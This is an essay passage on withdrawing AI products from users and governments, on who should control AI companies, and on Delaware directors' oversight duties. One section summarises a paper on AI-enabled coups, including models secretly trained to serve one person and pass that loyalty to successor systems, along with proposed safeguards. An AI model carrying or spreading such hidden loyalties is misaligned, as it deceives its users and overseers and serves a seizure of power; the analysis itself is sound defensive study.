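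The 0.1% figure understates the remaining attachment to GPT-4o, because people without a subscription couldn't choose it at all. Even so, six months with both models available gave most users time to get used to the new one. A better product isn't always a substitute, since some users still wanted GPT-4o even though GPT-5 could do nearly everything it did.

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that the company had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy and refunded its subscribers there. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate. OpenAI restored access on April 28 after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to its use of their data.

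*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, used the ban to measure how much programmers relied on ChatGPT. It tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half on the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks, so the recovery doesn't show that the programmers had learned to manage without ChatGPT. A follow-up with a larger sample, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that less experienced programmers produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, and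 hardly anyone had reorganized their work around it.

The US government did something similar in June 2026, when it used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over cybersecurity concerns. It lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, after agreeing on safeguards with the company, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Like the Italian authority, it withdrew a product to make the developer change something, and restored it when the developer did. Both governments got at least part of what they wanted within weeks, without having to find out how much harm a permanent ban would have done.

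### Removing Claude from the US government

A much larger withdrawal began on February 27, 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Most agencies had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon got six months because Claude was already embedded in military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Anthropic sued. By the end of September, one federal court had mostly ruled for the company, while another had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting under a different law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

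Civilian agencies moved quickly. The table draws on FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* and Nextgov/FCW's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026).

| Agency | Use of Claude | Response to the order |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | About 100 engineers wrote code with it | Moved to tools from OpenAI and Google, "easily" by its own account |
| State Department | StateChat, an internal chatbot with thousands of users | Switched to an older OpenAI model |
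| Office of Personnel Management | Summaries and drafting, on trial | Stopped almost immediately |
| Health and Human Services | Department-wide access | Switched it off, then waited for guidance |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and another in planning | Said it would meet the six-month deadline |

The model that replaced Claude in StateChat, the State Department's chatbot, had training data only up to May 2024, 13 months behind Claude's. This made StateChat somewhat worse, but staff still had a chatbot, partly because the department had designed it to run on more than one company's models. Several of the other agencies had barely started using Claude, so their quick exits are weak evidence of what happens when an organization depends on a model.

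The military depended on Claude, which was the first AI model to run on the Pentagon's classified networks and, until the dispute, the only large language model publicly known to be there. The military used it mainly to sift through intelligence reports, and forces fighting in Iran were using it when the ban began, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that before the ban, a Pentagon official had conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because rival companies were "just behind" in specialized government applications.

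In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on secure military networks, said that replacing one model with another was simple. But every replacement needed security approval, and engineers had to disconnect Claude from one system at a time. Users also had to unlearn what they knew about Claude's behavior. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

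Many of those users didn't want to switch. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported in March that some were deliberately slow to comply, and that others had gone back to doing Claude's work by hand in Excel. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its system for analyzing intelligence and choosing targets. The head of one contractor said that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle before the deadline. That was a reasonable bet, and any withdrawal that a court or a later deal might reverse faces the same problem, because people who expect the old product to return have little reason to spend money replacing it.

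Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's original six-month deadline for removing Claude was August 27, but a March memo moved it to September 2 and an April memo moved it to September 29. The Air Force didn't issue its own order until May 21. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) explains that contractors found it difficult even to make an accurate list of where they used Claude, because they had to look for it inside software bought from other companies, which might have bought it from someone else.

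Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant exemptions only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances" where a critical national security operation had no viable alternative. The government kept buying from Anthropic, which it had called a security risk, for the National Security Agency (NSA), a part of the Defense Department that had trouble finding a substitute. By April the NSA was using Mythos Preview, then the company's most powerful model, two sources told Axios for *Scoop* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the New York Times, adds that the White House chief of staff personally approved continued supply. Intelligence agencies didn't have enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current rival models, while Mythos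 could run on older ones.

Elsewhere the removal went faster than the contractors had feared. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said on September 10 that about 90% of classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". On October 5, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. That was a little over seven months after the order and about five weeks after the original deadline.

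Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had good reason to call the move a success. In March, a contractor had complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers. Both accounts could be right, because the rival models improved in between. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could do the work of four hours on government systems, but blamed this largely on restrictions on the military's AI platform, GenAI.mil, such as not letting people build agents or connect the AI to their email.

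Michael also said that relying on a single model, whoever made it, had been a mistake. The Pentagon now uses several, so it could probably drop the next supplier more easily. But it has not become less reliant on AI. One official at the same conference had told staff not to bring in any work they hadn't run through AI at least once.

### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

Removing Claude mostly meant changing software. The US program to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from telephone and internet networks gives a better idea of the cost of replacing hardware, some of it mounted on towers. Many small, often rural carriers had bought the equipment because it was cheap. Congress set up the program in 2020 to pay for replacing it, out of concern that China could use it to spy on Americans or disrupt their communications.

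Congress provided $1.9 billion. The carriers asked for about $5.6 billion, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the networks, accepted about $4.98 billion of that as reasonable. The FCC could therefore cover only around 40% of most carriers' costs. Carriers had a year from their first payment to finish the work, but many needed extensions, and the FCC warned that some rural networks might have to shut down. Congress did not authorize the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024, more than four years after it created the program.

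Companies such as Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung sold substitutes throughout. The main obstacle was money, along with the physical work of replacing equipment across large rural areas. The carriers were also small and served a small share of Americans. A government that orders a withdrawal without paying for it can evidently leave people with equipment they are forbidden to keep and can't afford to replace.

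The comparison applies more to AI data centers than to AI models. Canceling hundreds of billions of dollars in computing leases would cost far more than the whole Huawei program. But a data center is easier to reuse than a banned radio. If one developer lost its right to train models, another could rent the same chips, so the losses would be largest if the government restricted all developers at once.

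### Doing without AI

All of these withdrawals left people with an alternative. GPT-4o's users had GPT-5, Italians could bypass the block, and the Pentagon had ChatGPT and Grok. These cases are good evidence that a large organization can replace one AI supplier with another within months, at a tolerable cost. Doing without AI is presumably far harder, but nobody has tried it on a significant scale.

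The available adoption figures don't show how hard it would be to withdraw AI. Around the end of 2025, about 18% of American businesses told the Census Bureau they had recently used AI. In the federal government, FedScoop examined 20 agencies' AI inventories for 2025 and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or another Anthropic tool. The true share was almost certainly higher, because the inventories leave out the Defense Department and often don't name the model inside a product. But the inventories list the Office of Personnel Management's trial, which ended almost immediately, just as they would list a system that an agency could barely function without. The developers' computing commitments are no better as a measure of dependence, since they mainly reflect how much AI the companies expect to sell.

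Outages come closer to a real test because they take the service away without warning. Cheng, Lin and Zhao, in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that trading in American shares fell when ChatGPT went down, which suggests that some investors waited for it instead of doing the analysis themselves. But an outage of a few hours is a poor guide to the effects of a lasting withdrawal. It can understate the loss because people can postpone most work for that long, or overstate it because they have no time to hire anyone or revive an old method.

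A government could learn more by asking its own departments what they would do. After Trump's order, officials at Health and Human Services told each division to work out which of its systems depended on Claude and what could replace them, without changing anything yet. An exercise like that takes little effort, and officials could also ask each division what it would do if no AI model were available.

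## Who has a claim to control, and on what grounds

If outsiders can still change an AI company's direction, somebody has to choose the new one. Investors, employees, founders, experts, governments and the general public all have arguments for having a say, but these arguments don't all support the same kind of say. For example, someone who would suffer from a bad decision may deserve a right to block it but not a right to run the company.

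### Investors

The economist Milton Friedman made the classic case for shareholders in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970). He argued that executives work for the shareholders, so when they spend the company's money on a social cause, they are spending someone else's. In effect, they levy a tax and decide how to use it, which is a job for elected officials. Friedman thought executives should make as much money as they can within the "rules of the game".

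Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel added in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991) that shareholders have a reason to choose directors carefully. Lenders, suppliers and employees have contracts that fix most of what they get. Shareholders get whatever is left, so they gain from each good decision and lose from each bad one. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, by Mowshowitz's count, and its shareholders have no guarantee of getting their money back.

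The problem with shareholder control is that shareholders can lose only their stake. Suppose a release has a 99% chance of earning them $10 billion, and a 1% chance of wiping out their $100 billion stake and doing $5 trillion of damage to everyone else. Their expected gain is about $8.9 billion, so they have a financial reason to vote for it, even though the expected loss to everyone else is $50 billion.

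Friedman could reply that governments should change the rules, for example by making companies pay for the harm they do. But no company could pay $5 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit would not deter companies enough. The government would have to prevent the harm, and the strength of the investors' claim would then depend on how good the government's rules are.

Friedman's argument also counts against executives who want to regulate themselves. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Altman's view that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, and objects that nobody elected him to make that choice. Friedman generally opposed regulation, but he made much the same objection to businessmen who took on public functions.

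### Employees and other stakeholders

If bearing risk earns people a say, others besides investors have a claim to one. R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach* (1984) defined a stakeholder as anyone who can affect whether a company reaches its goals or who is affected by its pursuit of them. Stakeholder theorists hold that managers should weigh these people's interests for their own sake, and the duties of a public benefit corporation partly reflect this view.

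The economist Michael Jensen objected in 2001 that managers who must serve several groups, with no rule for trading one off against another, can justify almost anything they do and so are accountable to nobody. Stakeholder theorists can answer that these groups should have votes. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, for instance, the workforce elects half of the supervisory board, although the shareholders' side normally wins a tie.

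Employees can also claim control on democratic grounds. In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that if democracy is justified in governing a state, it is also justified in governing a firm, because both make binding decisions for their members. Critics reply that workers can quit. Dahl thought that leaving a job could be nearly as difficult as leaving a country, but that is hard to believe of AI researchers whom rival companies are eager to hire.

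Employees' better argument is that they know what is happening inside the company. But they are a small and well-paid group, and many own shares. When OpenAI's staff revolted in 2023, they were expecting to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. That makes them poor representatives of people who owned no shares, though it doesn't prove they acted for the money.

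### Founders

Anthropic tells investors that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The argument for giving them control is that they understand the technology, chose the mission, and have more reason than a passing shareholder to stick to it when it costs money. Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani argue more generally in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016) that founders sometimes see value outsiders can't yet assess, that they need secure control to pursue it, and that investors who dislike the arrangement can invest elsewhere.

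That last point counts against investors but not against the public, who never agreed to any terms. The founders' advantage also may not last. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that a founder's special insight tends to fade as the business changes, while the extra votes remain, so the votes should expire unless other shareholders renew them. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company more or less indefinitely.

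Founders haven't always accepted this argument from each other. When Musk was seeking control of OpenAI's planned for-profit arm in 2017, his co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to him that it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. This objection applies even to a well-meaning founder who is the best-qualified candidate, because others should still be able to remove that person.

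### Independent experts

Independent experts might judge whether an AI model has dangerous abilities better than voters would, and more honestly than the company that built it. The question is at least as technical as whether a drug is safe, which few people want to decide by referendum.

The philosopher David Estlund gave the standard objection to rule by experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Knowing more than other people doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule them. AI experts also disagree about something as basic as how dangerous AI is. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%, and more than a third put it at 10% or higher. Even if they all agreed on 5%, they couldn't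 settle by expertise alone whether the benefits were worth that risk.

Central banks show a way to avoid this problem. A legislature sets the goal and lets experts choose the means. The experts can have a great deal of authority, but the legislature can take it back.

### Elected governments

Elected governments can claim control on the grounds that the people who must obey them can also vote them out, which is not true of founders, trustees or experts. They also already decide who may run a nuclear reactor or sell a medicine, and they can compel companies to comply.

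But an elected official can act in undemocratic ways. Austin describes how President Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down, then had their leaders sign a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. The next morning, the Federal Trade Commission revealed that it had been investigating several of the companies. Congress did not vote on any of this. Austin concludes that AI governance must be representative, transparent and accountable, and that private deals between officials and executives meet none of these requirements.

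A defender of government control could fairly say that this is a reason to involve Congress and the courts, not to leave the decisions to companies. The objection from people in other countries is harder to answer. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and the other 96% can't vote in American elections, even though they use these companies' models and the companies' mistakes could hurt them.

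### Everyone affected

Many democratic theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin examined this all-affected principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He began with the problem that people can't vote on who belongs to the electorate without already having an electorate to hold that vote. The all-affected principle offers a way to define the electorate without a vote.

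If everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it, who gets a vote can depend on the outcome. Suppose some electorate must decide whether a developer will offer a model in Brazil. A yes would affect Brazilians, so they should have voted, but a no might leave them as they were, in which case they had no claim to a vote. So nobody can know who should vote until the vote is over. Goodin concluded that the electorate has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Since an electorate could in principle decide almost anything, that means nearly everyone in the world.

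Goodin accepted this conclusion, but most people take it as a sign that the argument has gone wrong. A company can't ask eight billion people about each release. Being affected by a decision also doesn't always give someone a say in it. Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if four men propose to a woman, her choice greatly affects all of them, but they don't get to vote on it.

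Nozick's example works because the woman has a right to decide about her own life. A company has no comparable right to put strangers in danger. As for the size of the electorate, people can have a say without voting on everything. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. On this view, the principle gives the public a strong claim over the few decisions in which everyone has a stake, such as whether to release a model that might help someone make a pandemic. It gives the public almost no claim over the rest, such as the color of a chatbot's buttons. Goodin also considered fallbacks for when a global electorate isn't feasible, such as limiting what a smaller group may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

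### Why perhaps nobody should have control

All of these arguments ask who should be in charge. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar gave a reason to distrust every answer in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). If AI frees a state from relying on people who might refuse an order, as Kulveit and colleagues warned, someone could use it to seize power deliberately. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three mechanisms:

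- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside a developer trains a model to serve one person while it appears to serve its users. That model then helps to build later ones and passes the loyalty on, perhaps into systems that an army will use.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people at a company or in a government have abilities that nobody else has yet, for example in hacking, weapons design or strategy, and use them before anyone can respond.

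A president is best placed to use the first mechanism, and a company's leaders the second. Transferring control between companies and the state therefore changes which coup is most likely but doesn't remove the danger. The second mechanism becomes more plausible as models do more of the work of building their successors, which Mowshowitz takes to be the core of Anthropic's business plan.

The proposed safeguards are meant to restore the need for cooperation. Developers should train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. Outside auditors should look for hidden loyalties, and security measures should stop even senior staff from tampering with a model. Several teams and institutions should have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no small group has them to itself. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier.

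Sharing control of a dangerous capability can reduce the risk of abuse. If one official in twenty would abuse it, giving one official sole control carries a 5% risk. If three officials must agree to use it, and each one's willingness to abuse it is independent of the others', the risk falls to 1 in 8,000. If one person appointed all three for their loyalty, the risk could be close to 5% again.

Sharing control can also increase the risk, to about 14% if each of the three could use the capability alone. This is why critics of dispersed control warn that giving more people access to a dangerous model creates more chances for misuse or theft. The best solution seems to be to require several people to agree before such a capability is used, but let fewer people stop its use. That would slow some legitimate uses, including in an emergency.

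All this assumes that AI becomes far more capable than it is today and that armies trust it much more. But a safeguard against a coup has to be in place before anyone attempts one, and the people best placed to install it are often the ones it would restrain.

### A share of the money without a share of the votes

In October 2026 AI companies began offering the public a share of their wealth. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes three plans. Its descriptions don't mention votes, so the last column of the table shows what voting power the shares could bring, inferred from each company's present structure.

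| Plan | Who would get the shares | Size | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge | A new public benefit fund | 5% of shares, worth $100 billion if the company is worth $2 trillion | None with Class N shares; a small minority with Class A |
| Musk's pledge | Every American child | One SpaceX share each, $10.5 billion in all | A tiny minority at most, and no power to remove Musk |
| Altman's idea | The US government, through a sovereign wealth fund | 5% of OpenAI | Depends on the terms; far short of what it takes to remove a director |

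Anthropic's structure separates ownership from control especially clearly. Anthropic says the founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A public fund could therefore own every Class A share and still lose every such vote by 49.9% to 50.1%. It would also have no part in choosing the trust's directors. VandeHei and Allen estimate that roughly 20% of the shares are earmarked for the public good, including earlier pledges by founders and employees. Donating those shares would give away a very large sum without changing who controls the company.

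Musk's gift would be worth about $140 per child. He hasn't said how it would work, but a parent or fund manager would presumably cast any votes on the child's behalf. Altman's plan is preliminary and would probably need approval from Congress. It would give Washington some influence, mainly because Washington already has the powers of a government. It would also give the government a financial interest in the growth of a company it regulates.

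Voters could come to have the same motive. Altman has in mind something like Alaska's fund, which invests oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend by about half. He became deeply unpopular, and his successor won office promising to restore it. People who received an AI dividend might be just as unforgiving of a government that slowed AI down.

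The plans offer something to people harmed by AI, similar to the compensation Goodin proposes as a fallback. But money can make up for a lost job better than for a lost life, and two of the three plans cover only Americans.

Some polling suggests public support for going much further. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 69% of survey respondents supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public wealth fund. *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half* (Cawley, 2026) attributes such support to employees, a narrower group than all Americans. Owning half the stock would normally give the fund control, or close to it, but not at a company with Anthropic's share classes unless the law also changed the voting rights.

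### Who the public wants in charge

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. Austin reports that in a 2026 Wall Street Journal poll, 57% favored immediate federal regulation and 63% favored a pause in AI development and data center construction to put safeguards in place. The second figure covers two different things, and some people may have wanted only fewer data centers. Austin also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65%, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 52% wanted the federal government rather than the states to take the lead.

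*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, but respondents were much less sure whom to trust with the job. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI. Asked which party would do better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

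People's trust in the government may depend on who runs it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026) found that supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were among the few groups with majority confidence in it, at 57%. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026) found that more people supported than opposed limits on the military's use of AI tools. People who dislike AI companies may still want them to be able to refuse a government.

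Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports on a poll that asked about control directly. Voters in both parties wanted the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. That is an easy choice to make, and the poll was for a new organization founded by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat. AI also ranked last among 13 issues that the voters said they cared about, so a majority can want the final say on AI without wanting to spend much time on it.

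### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly requires less of the public. Organizers choose a group at random to resemble the population, give its members time and expert advice, and ask for recommendations. This partly answers the objection that the all-affected principle needs an impossibly large electorate, because a good sample of 1,000 people can represent millions. However, nobody elected the members, and whoever picks the question and the experts can steer the result.

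AI companies have tried several similar exercises. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them online, without the long discussions of a true assembly. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. Researchers trained a small model on the public's principles and found it less biased than a comparison model and about as capable. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for Claude 3.

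OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI, but said in advance that it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for now. Meta held a forum that year in which about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Neither company had to do what the participants wanted. The exercises covered how a model should talk, but did not address whether to build it or who should run the company.

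In 2009 Facebook, now Meta, began letting users vote on changes to its policies and agreed to be bound by the result if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. Facebook had a billion users by then, so the result would have been binding only if some 300 million had voted, and the company abolished user voting.

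Assemblies have had more effect when a body with power took up their recommendations. Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended in 2017 that the country change its constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament wasn't obliged to agree, but it put the question to a referendum the next year, and 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban.

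## Directors' duties and the power to dismiss a chief executive

Citizens' assemblies can advise an AI company, but its directors have the legal duty to govern it, and their strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets out what their directors owe and to whom. SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas in 2024. Directors have a great deal of freedom under Delaware law and are rarely punished for using it badly.

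### Care, loyalty and business judgment

Directors owe a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Care means informing themselves before they decide and paying attention afterwards. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company rather than for themselves. Delaware law allows a company's charter to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Most large companies have such a clause.

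The business judgment rule also protects directors. William Allen (1996), then head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, explained the rule in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Judges look at how directors reached a decision, not whether it was a good one. Even if a judge thinks the decision "stupid" or "egregious", the directors aren't liable if they made an honest effort to inform themselves. Allen thought judges were badly equipped to second-guess business decisions, and that shareholders who wanted better judgment should have elected other directors.

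Suppose an AI company's directors read the test results for a new model, listen to the staff who think it is too dangerous, and release it anyway. If they have no conflict of interest, the rule probably protects them. It would also protect them if they held the model back and the company lost $10 billion in sales, as long as they believed that holding it back was best for the company. So directors are mostly wrong when they say the law forces them to put this quarter's profits before safety.

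### The duty to monitor

Most of what goes wrong in a large company never comes before the board as a decision. Prosecutors accused Caremark, a healthcare company with about 7,000 employees, of paying doctors to refer patients. The case cost the company about $250 million, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to stop the payments. The Delaware Supreme Court had held in 1963 that directors need not run a "system of espionage" against employees they had no reason to suspect. Chancellor William Allen, who heard the Caremark suit, read that decision narrowly. He concluded that directors must at least try to make sure that important information reaches them in time.

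But he set a very high bar for liability. Directors would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, because a stricter rule might discourage good people from joining boards. Caremark's board had an ethics committee and had hired outside auditors, so Allen called the claims extremely weak and approved a settlement made up mostly of promises to supervise better.

Shareholders rarely got much further until 2019, when Delaware's Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The court let a shareholder's suit go ahead because the board appeared to have made no effort to oversee food safety. It had no committee for the subject, no regular reports and no schedule for discussing it. Managers had received alarming test results, but the minutes contained no sign that they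 had told the board. The directors argued that regulators inspected the plants and that employees had safety manuals. The court replied that this showed only what managers were doing, and that the board itself had to try to monitor food safety because it was "mission critical" for Blue Bell.

Two years later, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) applied the same reasoning to the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. None of the board's five committees was responsible for overseeing airplane safety. According to the complaint, the audit committee, which handled risk, never mentioned the 737 MAX's safety between the plane's development and its grounding. The case settled for $237.5 million, as JD Supra reported, and the directors' insurers paid.

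*Marchand* also lists earlier suits that failed. Set beside the successful ones, they show what the courts were looking for.

| Company | What went wrong | What the board had in place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caremark (1996) | Alleged payments for patient referrals | Ethics committee, outside auditors | Settled, mostly for promises |
| AmSouth, a bank (2006) | $50 million in fines over money-laundering rules | Policies and periodic reports | Court dismissed the suit |
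| Citigroup (2009) | Billions lost on risky mortgages | Procedures for monitoring risk | Court dismissed the suit |
| General Motors (2015) | Deaths and injuries among customers | A system for reporting risk to the board | Court dismissed the suit |
| Blue Bell (2019) | Three deaths from listeria | Nothing specific to food safety | Suit went ahead |
| Boeing (2021) | Two crashes | Nothing specific to airplane safety | Suit went ahead, then settled |

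The results depended much more on whether the board had a system than on how much harm the company did. General Motors' customers also died, but its directors had tried to put a system in place.

### Whether an AI catastrophe would count

The risk that a frontier model helps someone start a pandemic seems at least as critical to the company that trains it as listeria is to an ice cream maker. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Pierluigi Matera, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) argues that directors need a reporting system for AI risks once AI becomes essential to the business. Matera focuses mainly on companies that use AI, but the argument is stronger for companies that build it.

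But these cases have mostly been about obeying the law, and catastrophic AI risk is much less regulated than food or aircraft. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, infers from a 2022 decision about a hack of the software company SolarWinds that the duty may extend to some risks that no binding law covers. The company would have to rely on the risky thing to an extraordinary degree, the risk would have to be widespread, and non-binding standards would have to call for companies to act on it. Frontier AI developers arguably meet all of these conditions, having signed safety commitments themselves. But the SolarWinds shareholders lost, so the decision is a weak basis for a lawsuit. Binding rules would be a better one. For example, the European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic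 risks, which makes at least part of the problem a matter of legal compliance.

*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation, suggests that juries could fill the gap. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta to pay $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million for addictive designs that harmed a teenager. Once juries award damages for a danger to users, a board can't treat it as an ordinary business risk. The presentation applies this to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit by the parents of a teenager who killed himself. They allege that GPT-4o fostered psychological dependence, and that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing time to beat a competitor's launch. An ignored warning of that kind would help a shareholder suing the directors, provided it reached the board. Juries are much less help with a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

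Even if the duty applies, it's easy to satisfy. OpenAI and Anthropic both have board-level safety committees, and shareholders who sue a board with such a committee usually lose. They would then have to prove that the directors knowingly ignored a warning. Delaware courts now apply the duty to executives too. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* explains that executives are expected to report warning signs upward, at least in their own area. So the law helps bad news reach the board, but leaves the directors almost free to decide how to respond.

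### Who can sue over a failure of oversight

The victims of the Boeing crashes and their families could sue the company for their own losses, but they had no claim under the directors' duty to monitor. Zurn acknowledged that this might seem callous. Directors owe that duty to the company, so the claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to bring it. Shareholders can take over the claim only if they give specific reasons why a majority of the directors can't be trusted with that decision, and any money recovered still goes to the company.

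Claims that shareholders bring on the company's behalf cover very little of the harm. In the earlier example of a disastrous release, they could claim at most about $100 billion, 2% of the $5 trillion that outsiders lost, and no group of directors could pay even the $100 billion.

Oversight suits also come late, if at all. Yehonatan Shiman wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the first such suit against a public company director to reach trial may have been an $8 billion claim against Meta's leaders in July 2025, almost three decades after *Caremark*. The parties settled on the second day of trial.

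### Balancing interests in a public benefit corporation

Directors of public benefit corporations must weigh other people's interests alongside the shareholders', but Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* makes this duty hard to enforce. The public benefit named in a company's charter does not give directors a duty to any member of the public. Courts must accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve. Unless the charter says otherwise, getting the balance wrong without a conflict of interest does not count as disloyalty under the clause that excuses directors from damages. A suit would therefore usually have to seek a court order instead of money from the directors.

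Section 367 also limits who can bring one. If V is the value of all the company's shares, the people suing must together own shares worth at least

- 0.02 × V, if the company is private
- the smaller of 0.02 × V and $2 million, if a national stock exchange lists its shares

In a private company valued at $965 billion, shareholders need a combined stake of 2%, or $19.3 billion, before they can sue. In a listed company worth $1.5 trillion, 2% would be $30 billion, so the $2 million limit applies instead. That is about 0.00013% of the company, and two thousand people with $1,000 of shares each could reach it together. The 2% figures assume that all shares are worth the same, because the law sets that threshold as a percentage of the number of shares.

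Listing its shares in November 2026 therefore made Anthropic much easier to sue. A charity that invests $2 million in the company can now ask a court whether the directors have neglected the mission, and a hedge fund can sue if it thinks they have neglected its returns. The statute doesn't require the shares to carry votes, so the public benefit fund that Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares could sue even if it never wins a vote. The listing may also lead the directors to put more weight on profit, which is the usual worry about the stock market.

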